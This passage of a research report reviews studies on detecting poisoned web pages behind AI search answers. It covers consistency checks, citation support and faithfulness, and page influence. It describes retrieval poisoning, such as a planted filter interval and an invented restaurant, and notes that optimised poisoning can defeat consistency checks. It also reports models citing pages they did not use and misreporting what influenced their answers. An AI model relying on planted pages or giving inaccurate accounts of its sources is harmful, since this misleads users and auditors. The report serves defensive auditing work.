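A claim-by-claim comparison would catch Sol Azteca, but also every unrelated change between the two reports. In *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, Pykälä and Kaski (2026) gave Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity prompt ten times and listed the organisations, products, techniques and other named things in each report. They measured overlap as the number of items two reports share, divided by the number of distinct items across both. The median overlap was 0.12 for names and just over 0.01 for cited web addresses.

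The reports typically contained 162 different names. Two reports of that size with an overlap of 0.12 share about 35 names, and each has about 127 that the other lacks. An auditor looking for one planted product would have to check all 127. Running the agent more often to build up a list of normal names did not solve this, because for most kinds of name the tenth report still added new ones. The exact figures may not hold elsewhere, because they come from one agent answering one very open question, and language models extracted the names.

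Claim-by-claim comparison is much more practical for a short answer to a narrow question. An auditor who had the filter answer produced without page E would immediately notice the change from 24 months to six, but that answer is hard to get while page E is on the web.

### Asking again

Answers vary a good deal even when nobody has planted anything for the test. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent each of 200 questions that call for a list to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 responses over three days in July 2026. Two answers to the same question from the same engine and country had different first items 32% of the time. Even when two ChatGPT answers had the same reported search query and cited the same websites, their lists differed somewhat.

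Small changes in wording add to the variation. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared the sources that Google's services returned when questions were repeated and when they were given cosmetic edits, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark. The comparison used rank-biased overlap, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top of the list.

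| Comparison of sources | AI Overviews | Gemini | Ordinary Google results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, two runs | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| After a cosmetic edit | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

After an edit, the wording of the answer tended to change more when the sources changed more. But *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of search on Reddit, found that identical queries often retrieved substantially different sources yet produced answers in similar language.

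Repeating a query the next day may reveal little more than repeating it the same day. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, describes a 45-day study of four engines by Schulte and colleagues. The overlap of sources was about 0.34–0.42 from day to day, and about the same for repeats within 24 hours. Citations drift over longer periods. When Chen and Koudas compared how often ChatGPT cited different pages of the same website, 40% of the variation between pages persisted after two weeks and 14% after ten weeks.

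An answer can also change because the world has changed. Hours before a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua, Grossman and colleagues found an AI Overview that named Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, claimed he had won. Someone who asked again the next day might have got a different answer because the match had taken place.

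A disagreement between two runs is weak evidence of poisoning, as the filter example shows. Suppose again that the tool answers "24 months" in 80% of runs with page E on the web and in 5% of runs without it, and otherwise answers "six months". Two runs then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time with page E and 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time without it, so a disagreement is about 3.4 times as likely with the page. If one question in 1,000 has such a page behind it, seeing a disagreement raises the probability of poisoning from 0.1% to about 0.34%. This is a favourable case, because the question has one correct answer. If a question's clean answers already disagreed 32% of the time, as first items did on average in *Ask Again*, the same disagreement would be no evidence of poisoning.

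A stable answer is only weak evidence that the answer doesn't come from a poisoned source, because more successful poisoning makes the wrong answer more consistent. If page E turns up in every search and the model always believes it, every run will give 24 months. *When Context Bites* (2026) reports that models often gave poisoned answers higher probabilities than clean ones and produced them consistently, which defeated checks based on uncertainty or consistency. Those attacks used text optimised for this effect, so a plain false claim may not produce it as reliably.

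Repeating a query more times mainly gives a better estimate of what the tool usually answers. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that eight runs almost always identified the most common first item when it led the next by at least 40 percentage points. When the lead was 10 points or less, eight runs identified it only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60% of the time. In the filter example, "24 months" leads by 60 points, so eight runs would be enough to show that the tool usually gives that answer, but not what it would answer without page E.

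Repeating a query is more useful to an auditor who can see which pages each run retrieved, because some runs may miss the poisoned page by chance. In the forum experiments, the invented name never appeared in runs where the altered page did not reach the agent. If page E turns up in 12 of 20 runs, and "24 months" appears in ten of those and in none of the eight runs without page E, the auditor has a good reason to read that page.

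Ordinary pages produce the same pattern. In *From Prompt to Recommendation*, Tannenbaum (2026) analyzed repeated runs of the same questions, using data from Aiso, a company that tracks how brands appear in AI answers. Runs that cited a brand's own website mentioned the brand more often than runs that did not, by 40 percentage points for GPT and 49 for Gemini. The citation may not cause all of this difference, since a model that is going to name a brand may be more likely to cite its website. In the filter example, the recall would also appear only in the runs that retrieved page D. The auditor would then know that two pages affect the answer, but not which one is poisoned.

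### Asking another engine

A second engine may not retrieve the poisoned page, so its answer can serve as a rough substitute for the missing clean answer. Grossman and colleagues found that even Google's own AI Overviews, Gemini and ordinary search results shared only 11–18% of their sources on average. The second engine may still retrieve the poisoned page, though, since most of the platforms in the live-web test cited the posts about the invented concept.

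Engines also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with poisoning. In 94% of the comparisons in *Ask Again*, switching engines changed the lists more than repeating the question did. When asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in all 200 of their answers. Perplexity never mentioned Kambala and gave the same three sports in all 100 of its answers. Each engine was consistent about its first choice, so someone using only one would have seen no sign of the disagreement. Disagreement alone does not show that any list is wrong or that someone planted a page.

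The gap between engines was smaller for questions with more settled answers, so a contradiction about a filter interval deserves more attention than one about folk sports. Suppose the second engine answers "six months" and doesn't mention a recall, because it found pages like A, B and C but neither D nor E. The user then has good reason to doubt the 24 months, and equally good reason to wonder whether the first engine made up the recall.

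## Whether the cited page supports the sentence

A page supports a sentence if it states or implies what the sentence claims. This property, called citation support, is the easiest for a reader to audit because it requires only the answer and the cited page.

### Precision and recall

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) introduced the two usual measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their sentence. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support.

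precision = citations that support their sentence / all citations in the answer

recall = sentences with full support from their citations / all sentences that make a claim about the world

An auditor needs to measure both precision and recall. An answer of ten sentences with a single accurate link has 100% precision but 10% recall. Linking every sentence to every page on the web would produce high recall but very low precision.

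The annotators in that study judged each sentence by imagining "According to the cited page" in front of it and deciding whether an ordinary listener would agree. In the filter example, the cartridge does last 24 months according to page E, and the manufacturer did recall batch 7 according to page D. Both citations support their sentences, so precision is 2/2, or 100%. Both sentences are fully supported, so recall is also 100%. The answer gets a perfect score even though its first sentence is false.

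The check compares a sentence with a page, so it can only find errors that arose between the two.

| Where "24 months" came from | Page linked | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented it | A | Fails, because page A gives six months |
| The model mistook a 24-month warranty on page A for the interval | A | Fails |
| An honest page contains a misprint | The page with the misprint | Passes |
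| Someone planted it on page E | E | Passes |

A support check catches claims that the agent made up or misread, but it passes an accurate report of a poisoned page. It would also have passed the agent's citation for Sol Azteca, the invented restaurant in the forum experiments, because the altered Reddit text did recommend it.

Making a tool more faithful to its sources does not solve the problem, because a tool that copied page E word for word would easily pass this check. In the 2023 audit, the engines whose sentences stayed closest to the wording of their cited pages tended to have the highest precision, with a correlation of 0.80 across the four engines.

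A pass can even be very weak evidence for poisoning. If every claim taken from a poisoned page passes and 89% of other claims do (roughly the rate in a 2026 audit of Google described below), a pass raises the odds that the claim came from a poisoned page by a factor of 1/0.89, or about 1.12.

A citation can also pass when the answer does not endorse the page's claim. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* points out that an answer can cite a source negatively. If the tool had written "One guide gives 24 months, but three others give six" and linked page E for the first half, the citation would pass and the user would be well informed.

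### When a page supports only part of a sentence

Liu, Zhang and Liang sort citations by whether they support all, part or none of the sentence. A citation that supports only part of the sentence counts towards precision only if the sentence's citations together support all of it and no single citation does. For example, if a sentence lists two health benefits of cycling and cites one page for each, both citations count.

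Suppose the filter answer reads: "Change it every 24 months, or sooner if the water slows [E]. Batch 7 was recalled [D]." Page E gives the 24 months but doesn't mention slow water, which came from the model's training. Page E therefore supports only part of the sentence, and no other link supports the rest, so precision and recall both fall to 50%. The check flags the sentence that contains the false claim, but only because the advice about slow water is unsupported. An editor who compared the sentence with page E would find the 24 months there and delete the sensible advice about slow water, which would return both scores to 100% but make the answer worse.

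A more cautious tool might write "every six to 24 months [A][E]". Page A supports one end of the range and page E the other, so an annotator could reasonably count both links and give the sentence full marks. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) has a separate label for claims on which the cited pages conflict, such as the release date of a film that one page dates to 2023 and another to 2024. An annotator using that label would flag the disagreement between A and E. Flagging such conflicts is the most useful thing a support check can do against a poisoned page, but it depends on the tool also citing a page that isn't poisoned, which it did not do in the original filter answer.

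Partial support is common enough to change the result of an audit. *OpenBioRQ (2026)*, a set of unsolved biomedical questions for AI agents, includes a check of 4,649 citations that three models made to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, supported part of it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in 15.9%. An auditor could therefore report that 37% of the citations were supported, or 84% if partial support counts.

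### What audits have found

Several audits have checked whether cited pages support the sentences in large numbers of answers, but they compared different things. In early 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang sent 1,450 questions to each of four engines (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat) and had 34 people compare the sentences in the answers with the pages they cited.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested nine search tools and research agents on 303 questions in August 2025. A language model judged whether each source supported each statement. Its judgments correlated only 0.62 with those of human annotators, so small differences between tools mean little.

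Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending Google queries in March and April 2026 and collected the 7,583 AI Overviews that appeared. They split these answers into 98,020 single claims and had a model compare each claim with all the pages its answer cited. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) sent 11,200 questions from the Stack Exchange forums to ten models from five companies and compared 761,495 citing sentences with the page each one linked to.

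| Audit | Unit checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Sentences | 51.5% had full support |
| Liu, Zhang and Liang | Citations | 74.5% supported their sentence |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Citations | 31.4% accurate for GPT-5 with ordinary search, 79.1% for its research agent |
| Xu and colleagues | Claims, against every cited page | 89.0% had support |
| Seo and colleagues | Citations | 69.4% reflected their page adequately |

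The table doesn't show a steady improvement since 2023, because Xu and colleagues passed a claim if any page cited in the answer supported it, even loosely, and half of their queries were about sports. Most failed claims were missing from the cited pages (7.0% of all claims). The pages contradicted 2.7% of all claims and conflicted with one another on 1.4%.

Results look worse for whole answers than for single claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature? (2026)* summarises a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50–90% of the responses from seven models were not fully supported. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were not fully supported. If statements failed independently at that rate, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported.

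Citation failures are so common that they are poor evidence of an attack. Seo and colleagues scored each citation on whether the sentence reflected the page, whether that type of source suited the subject, and whether the page's purpose suited the question. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of answers had at least one citation that failed at least one of these tests. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) review earlier audits, including the 2025 test by Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, and note that ordinary tools also make up links.

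The same scores suggest that about one citation in five would pass a support check but still deserve a second look. In 19.8% of citations, the sentence reflected the page and the page's purpose suited the question, but the type of source was unsuitable, such as a personal blog cited on a medical question. This figure does not measure how often sources are poisoned, since some of these pages may be accurate and even an official-looking page can be poisoned.

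Choosing a model with accurate citations does not remove the problem either, because the model may still cite unsuitable sources. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources in 12.3% of citations, compared with 42.3% for GPT-5, but it used unsuitable types of source in 30.1%, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5. All ten models reached the same conclusion on a question about vitamin A in fish oil, but Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs.

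Both of these large 2026 audits missed pages where an attacker might well plant text. Seo and colleagues could download only 58.3% of the cited addresses, and forums and question-and-answer sites were the most likely to block them. Xu and colleagues left out Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which supplied 14.2% of the Overviews' citations. If an Overview had recommended Sol Azteca and cited only the Reddit thread, the audit would have excluded it. If it had also cited other pages, the claim would have counted as unsupported, because the checker had not read the thread. Even if the excluded pages supported every such claim, about 5.3% of all claims would still have failed. Some of those failures were not the tool's fault, because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers downloaded them.

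### Finding the claims that rest on one page

A support check can still show an auditor where to look, because it breaks the answer into claims and links each one to a page. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues use a grid with a row for each claim, a column for each listed source, and a mark wherever the source supports the claim. A row with a single mark is a claim that only one listed source supports.

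| Claim in the filter answer | Page D | Page E |
|---|---|---|
| Change the cartridge every 24 months | | Supports |
| The manufacturer recalled batch 7 | Supports | |

Both rows have one mark, so the grid does not show which page is poisoned and which is honest. But it does narrow the doubt about the answer to two questions that someone can settle elsewhere. The manufacturer's manual would give the correct interval, and the manufacturer's recall notices would confirm the recall.

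The researchers also use the grid to calculate source necessity. They find the smallest set of sources that together support every statement that has any support, and divide its size by the number of sources listed. The filter answer scores 2/2, or 100%. On their scorecard, a high score is good because it means the tool has not padded its list with redundant links. But a high score is also a warning about poisoning. At 100%, every listed page is the only support for at least one claim, so a false claim could rest on a single poisoned page.

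Checking every claim in a long answer against every cited page requires software. The AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected averaged 13 claims and eight cited pages. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, GPT-5's research agent averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources, or roughly 2,600 pairs to check. An operator could run these checks automatically and show readers which claims have only one source.

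The check also has to go back to the original page. In some research tools, one agent writes notes on its sources and another writes the report from those notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame? (2026)* traces a case in which a note cited an OECD report for several figures that the report did not support. The final report repeated the figures with the same citation. Checking the final report against the note would not have caught the error, because the note already contained it.

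### Pages read but not cited

A link check covers only the pages that the tool linked. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how many relevant pages search tools leave out, using about 14,000 logged conversations from spring 2025. Perplexity's Sonar models visited about ten relevant pages per question and cited three or four. Google's Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, though in 34% it had not fetched any web page. OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared to cite almost everything it read, but the researchers think its logs left out many pages it had visited.

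Newer data show a wide gap for OpenAI too. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data ChatGPT's website sent to the browser while it answered, between March and July 2026.

| ChatGPT setting | Searches per answer | Main pages returned | Pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 2.4 | 39.4 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.1 | 18.7 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 11.8 | 73.5 | 7.8 |
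| GPT-5.5 Instant | 1.5 | 23.5 | 6.5 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 answered fewer of the test questions, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The gap readers face may be larger than these numbers, because the researchers counted a page as cited if ChatGPT attached it to a displayed source, even when the page had no visible link of its own. However, the model may have seen only a snippet of some returned pages, though a snippet was enough for the planted restaurant.

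The number of links in an answer depends on the product and on how researchers access it. Allaham and Diakopoulos put 712 questions to four tools through their ordinary websites, and 8.8% of the answers had no citations. Gemini, which had rarely given a link in the 2025 logs, now averaged 7.3 sources per answer. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption (2026)* reports averages of 6.9 citations for ChatGPT, 12.1 for Google's AI Overviews and 16.4 for Perplexity. But when Chen and Koudas sent their home-internet questions to small models through the companies' APIs, 30.8% of ChatGPT's answers and 15.6% of Gemini's had no citations. For Perplexity the figure was 95.8%, so an outside reviewer who tested it this way would have had almost nothing to check.

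A link check can't detect a poisoned page that the tool used but didn't link. Suppose the tool had used page E without linking it and answered, "Change it every 24 months. Batch 7 was recalled [D]." The only citation is accurate, so precision is 100%. Recall falls to 50% because the first sentence has no citation, but the reader still has no page to open for it. Some tools link a page that the model did not use, which is worse because it can send the reader to the wrong place. If an answer has no links, recall is zero and precision is undefined (0/0).

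Some tools list sources below the answer without attaching them to any sentence. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, YouChat's research agent listed an average of 57 sources per answer, and 66.3% of its listed sources were not attached to any sentence. If page E were one of these, no link in the text would lead to it, but an auditor could still find it by comparing every claim with every listed page.

### How often readers open the links

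All of this assumes that someone looks at the cited pages, and few readers do. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) studied the March 2025 browsing of 900 US adults who had agreed to install tracking software. Participants clicked a source cited in an AI Overview on about 1% of visits to pages that had one. The count covers only the first three cited links, so the true rate may be slightly higher.

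People also clicked ordinary search results less often when there was an Overview, on 8% of visits compared with 15% without one, and ended their browsing session more often, on 26% of visits compared with 16%. People chose what to search for, so the Overview may not have caused all of these differences. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38%, which is better evidence that the answers themselves keep people from reading further.

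One likely reason is the time checking takes. Annotators in the 2023 audit needed about four minutes to assess an answer with citations, including rating its fluency and helpfulness. An answer's apparent quality is also a poor guide to which links need checking. Among the four engines in that audit, those with less accurate citations got higher helpfulness ratings.

If 10,000 people saw the filter answer as an AI Overview and behaved like the people in the browsing study, about 100 would click a cited source. Those who opened page E would find a tidy guide that gives 24 months, and would probably trust the answer more. About 800 would click an ordinary search result, where they might come across page A, B or C. Since Overviews and ordinary results share only some of their sources, the results below the answer are a better place to look for this error than the links inside it.

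## Whether the cited page is the one the model used

An auditor can follow an answer's links to the right page only if they point to the pages the model used. A citation is faithful if the model relied on the cited page when it wrote the sentence. Citation faithfulness is separate from citation support. In the filter example, a citation can have both properties, either one alone, or neither.

| | The model used the cited page | The model did not use it |
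|---|---|---|
| The page supports the sentence | The model takes "24 months" from page E and links E | The model remembers "six months" from training and links page A |
| The page does not support the sentence | The model mistakes a 24-month warranty on page A for the interval and links A | The model takes "24 months" from page E and links A |

A reader who opens the link can check whether the page supports the claim, but not whether the model used the page. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, though their formal definition of a faithful citation also requires support. Here, a citation is faithful if the model used the page, whether or not the page supports the claim. This keeps the four combinations of support and use separate.

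The original filter answer belongs in the top left cell. Its link to page E is faithful, so an auditor who follows it reaches the page that needs investigating.

### Writing first and citing afterwards

A model can produce a statement without relying on a page and then cite one that seems to fit, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. In their example, a model has learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. One document in the context says so, and another says that Berlin has the best nightlife. The model may cite the first document because it agrees with what the model learned, or even the second because it contains the word "Berlin". If it cites the first, the output is identical to that of a model that used the document.

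Some systems are designed to write an answer first and then search for pages to back it up. Others write the citations with the answer, but the two steps can still be partly separate. Command R+, the model Wallat and colleagues tested, first writes a version without citations and then one with them. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) quotes Google as saying that its models identify more supporting web pages while they generate a response. This suggests that the system chooses some links to support the text, though it does not show that the linked pages went unused.

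Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, start a citation. They gave it the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then copied internal values from one run into the other to see which ones triggered the citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name, such as "Uganda", appeared in both the question and the document. The model's internal state at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences. The citation may therefore come from a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer. However, the researchers did not trace how the model produced the answer, and this analysis used only one document at a time.

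When several pages contain the same fact, formatting and chance also affect which one the model cites. *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) studied pairs of pages that a GPT-5.4 search agent had retrieved and that supported the same fact. The researchers rewrote one page of each pair either as continuous prose or with headings and lists, and left the rest of the context unchanged. The structured version received an average of 0.50 more citations per answer than the prose version, while the other page in the pair lost almost none. When the researchers generated answers again from identical contexts, 15% of the decisions on whether to cite the page changed. The experiment measured only citations, so it doesn't show which page the model used.

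### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues introduced a test for citations that follow matching words:

1. The model answers a question from a fixed set of passages, with citations.
2. The researchers copy a few words from one of its statements and add them to a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. They run the model again with the altered passage.
4. They check whether the model now cites the altered passage.

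When the researchers planted words in an unrelated passage, Command R+, which has 104 billion parameters, cited that passage in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had identified as relevant but had not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else. However, the test had no control to show how often the model would have cited those passages without the planted words.

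Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added that control. They ran the same context without the planted words and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

In their main test, the researchers added four words to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the sentence. Removing those words restores the original context, and they had set the model to give the same output for the same context, so the control rate had to be zero.

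The control matters much more for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Because the researchers selected passages that the model already cited, the citation rate without planting was 100% when any citation of the passage counted. After planting, it was 79–90%, which would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the copied sentence, planting raised the rate by 11–20 percentage points.

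In one example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited a passage from an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of an episode of a Batman television series and ran the question again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the passage about Ledger was still in the context.

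Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. The table gives the attributable rate in the main test.

| Dataset | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
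| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Rewarding correct answers did not reduce the rate. The only statistically significant difference was an increase of 3.0 points for R-Search on RAGTruth. In most cases the samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven points, so a smaller improvement could have been missed. Every model received the same five passages, so the agents could not search for themselves. They may cite differently when they choose their own sources.

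The low rates on RAGTruth may be encouraging for AI search tools, which also read web text. But RAGTruth's answers are also longer, and the researchers could not tell whether the web text or the longer answers explained the low rates.

A moved citation shows that a few matching words can attract a link, but the model may really have used the passage about Ledger the first time. The 14% is therefore not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model told to answer only from the passages could cite it simply by following that instruction. But a citation that stays in place may still be post-rationalized, since a model that answers from memory can keep linking the same suitable page.

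### Answers from memory with links attached

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether an answer came from the context or from memory. They chose a value that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, usually a date, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. A model that reports the false value has used the context, while one that repeats the original has relied on memory. An operator could test the filter answer the same way by changing "24" to "30" on page E. If the tool then answered "30 months", it would have taken the figure from that page.

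Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2–15.7% of the values the researchers could test came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest. The researchers moved most dates by 18 to 40 years, so a model could reject a false date as implausible. When they moved dates by only two to five years, the rates fell from 8.2% to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the largest.

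Citations did not show whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the context. The four larger models cited a source for 89–100% of their claims from memory, about the same as for claims from the context. In one case, the passages dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model answered 1037, the date from its memory, and cited two of those passages.

A software check for citation support did no better than chance at separating the two kinds of claim. Abbas and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because a model that answers from memory picks a page that agrees with its answer. That holds for ordinary pages, where the date on the page would match the one in the model's memory and a support check would find nothing wrong. But the edited passages here no longer agreed with the model's answer. A careful reader would have noticed that the date on the page was 1866, and the checker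 missed it.

### Commercial tools and larger models

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna with OpenAI's web search on 225 facts that had changed after the model's training data ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. In 53.6% of its searches, the model opened no page and worked from the search results alone. In 2.6% of its answers, it cited a page that contradicted the answer.

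The researchers call these citations unfaithful, but their measure is closer to a check of whether the cited page supports the answer. It counts a citation as unfaithful if the model used the page but misread it, and it misses pages the model didn't use that happen to agree with the answer. The rate of unfaithful citations was zero for facts that had not changed. We would expect this even if the model had answered every question from memory, because its memory and the pages would agree.

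Cited pages contradicted the answer far more often when the answer was out of date. In tests that asked for sources and gave GPT-5.6 Luna and several open models the same search results, 27 of 33 citations for outdated answers led to a page that contradicted the answer, compared with 6 of 694 for up-to-date answers. The outdated answers may have come from old pages in the search results rather than from memory. For 70% of the sports questions, at least one search snippet still gave the player's former club. Some answers may therefore have taken an outdated fact from one page and cited another page that had the correct one.

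Some evidence suggests that larger models also leave sources unused. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on scientific questions. The model was good at identifying the relevant documents, with a precision of 0.904, but the details of its answers typically did not come from them. That conclusion rests on a manual review and an automated score, not on an experiment that changed the documents.

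In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked eleven frontier models what their answers relied on. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the model had to end its reply with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on. The researchers also asked each question four times without the suggestion, to see whether it had changed the answer.

| Model | Named the suggestion when it had changed the answer | Named it when it had made no difference |
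|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |

Each model's score is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of case. The eleven models scored 0.50–0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. The test did not cover reliance on web pages, and the models may do better or worse at reporting that. Still, the results are a good reason not to settle the filter case by asking the tool which page it used.

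The source lists that companies show to outsiders also do not establish which page the model used. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* compared the sources cited in 180 ChatGPT responses with the search results displayed alongside them. Only 5 of the 604 cited URLs were among the 1,481 displayed results, so ChatGPT probably did not choose its sources from the displayed list.

### When the link points to the wrong page

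An unfaithful citation can hide that a claim came from a poisoned page, or credit the page with a claim it did not supply. The first row of the table shows the original filter answer, and the other rows change only the link.

| Sentence | Page used | Page linked | Support check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change it every 24 months | E | E | Passes |
| Change it every 24 months | E | A | Fails, because A gives six months |
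| Batch 7 was recalled | D | E, which does not mention the recall | Fails |
| Batch 7 was recalled | D | E, which repeats the recall notice | Passes |

In the second row, a support check catches the false claim but does not lead to page E. The auditor sees an accurate page that gives six months and may reasonably conclude that the model invented the 24-month figure. If a tool then repaired the citation by finding a retrieved page that supports the sentence, it would link page E, and the false answer would pass the support check.

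The planting test suggests that a model is more likely to link an honest page if the page contains the words "24 months", perhaps in a warranty. An auditor who only searched the page for that number would accept the citation, but reading the sentence around it would show that it doesn't support the answer. If an honest page misprinted the interval as 24 months, even a careful auditor would accept the citation and blame the wrong publisher.

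The case in the last row is the hardest to catch. The author of page E can easily repeat a genuine recall notice, and the model can then cite page E for a fact it took from page D. A reader who follows the link finds the recall confirmed on the same page as the false advice to change the cartridge every 24 months. The genuine notice makes that advice look more reliable, and page D isn't cited for the recall.

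### Training models to name what they used

Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method, CREDIT, that bases attribution on what changed the answer. For each training question, the model answers once with a piece of information present and four times without it. The information counts as influential if the first answer matches it and at most one of the other four does. It counts as making no difference if the first answer does not match it or at least three of the others do. The researchers then rewrite only the last line of the model's response to name the source if it was influential or say "none" if it was not, and train the model on the corrected responses.

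On user suggestions, this raised the score of Qwen3-8B, an open model, from 0.49 to 0.86. In a test closer to the case of page E, with passages written to argue for a wrong answer, the score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. When the context contained two conflicting sources, the score reached only 0.75, mostly because the model failed to name sources that had changed its answer. Search answers usually draw on more than two sources and make more than one claim, and the researchers have not tested longer answers or models above 14 billion parameters.

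In the filter example, the tool gives "24 months" in 5% of runs without page E. In four such runs, that answer would appear at most once about 99% of the time, so the method would nearly always label page E as influential. A model that had learned to report this correctly would name page E as the source of "24 months", even if the link beside the sentence led to page A.

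## Measuring a page's influence by removing it

Because an operator has the retrieval log, it can remove one page from the context, keep everything else the same, and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same sentence. That change in probability is the page's influence on the sentence. The operator can measure it without asking the model which page it used.

A page's influence on an answer does not depend on whether the answer links to it. If the tool took "24 months" from page E but linked page A, removing page E would make that sentence much less likely, while removing page A would hardly affect it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the search for the text that caused a statement "contributive attribution", to distinguish it from checking whether a source supports the statement.

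### Removing one page at a time

The simplest measure of influence is the leave-one-out score:

influence of page *i* = *p*(sentence | all pages) − *p*(sentence | all pages except *i*)

The operator gives the model the context, the question and the answer up to the sentence, then reads off the probability of each token in the sentence without generating new text. Multiplying these gives the probability of the sentence. This covers only one exact wording, so another wording, such as "every two years", would need its own calculation. The invented figures below count all wordings of a claim together.

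| Page removed | Probability of "24 months" | Page's influence | Probability of the recall sentence | Page's influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | | 0.76 | |
| A, B or C | 0.83 | −0.03 | 0.76 | 0 |
| D | 0.80 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0 |

Page E's influence on the false sentence is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Pages A, B and C each have a slightly negative influence because they contradict the sentence and make it less likely.

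In this example, page E's influence equals its skew, but the two can differ. Skew compares the answer with one from a web without page E, where the search might have returned another page in its place. Influence compares the answer with one generated after page E is removed from the context and not replaced. A research agent may also have run further searches because of page E, and the pages they found stay in the context after the operator removes E. The leave-one-out score would then miss part of page E's effect.

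Testing ten pages takes eleven passes through the model, one with all the pages and one with each page removed. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) made this more than 300 times faster by combining several shortcuts. It reused calculations for the text before the removed part, tested whole paragraphs before testing the sentences in the most influential ones, and replaced the original model with a smaller one. The results were approximate, but computing them took less time than generating the answer.

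Their score subtracts logarithms of probabilities instead of the probabilities, so page E scores ln 0.80 − ln 0.05 = 2.77. A page that raised a sentence's probability from 0.001 to 0.016 would score the same, so an auditor should look at the probabilities too.

### When two pages make the same claim

Suppose the author of page E also publishes page F, a copy, and the tool retrieves both. It shortens each extract slightly to fit six pages into the context. The operator tests every combination of the two:

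| Poisoned pages in the context | Probability of "24 months" |
|---|---|
| E and F | 0.80 |
| E only | 0.77 |
| F only | 0.76 |
| Neither | 0.05 |

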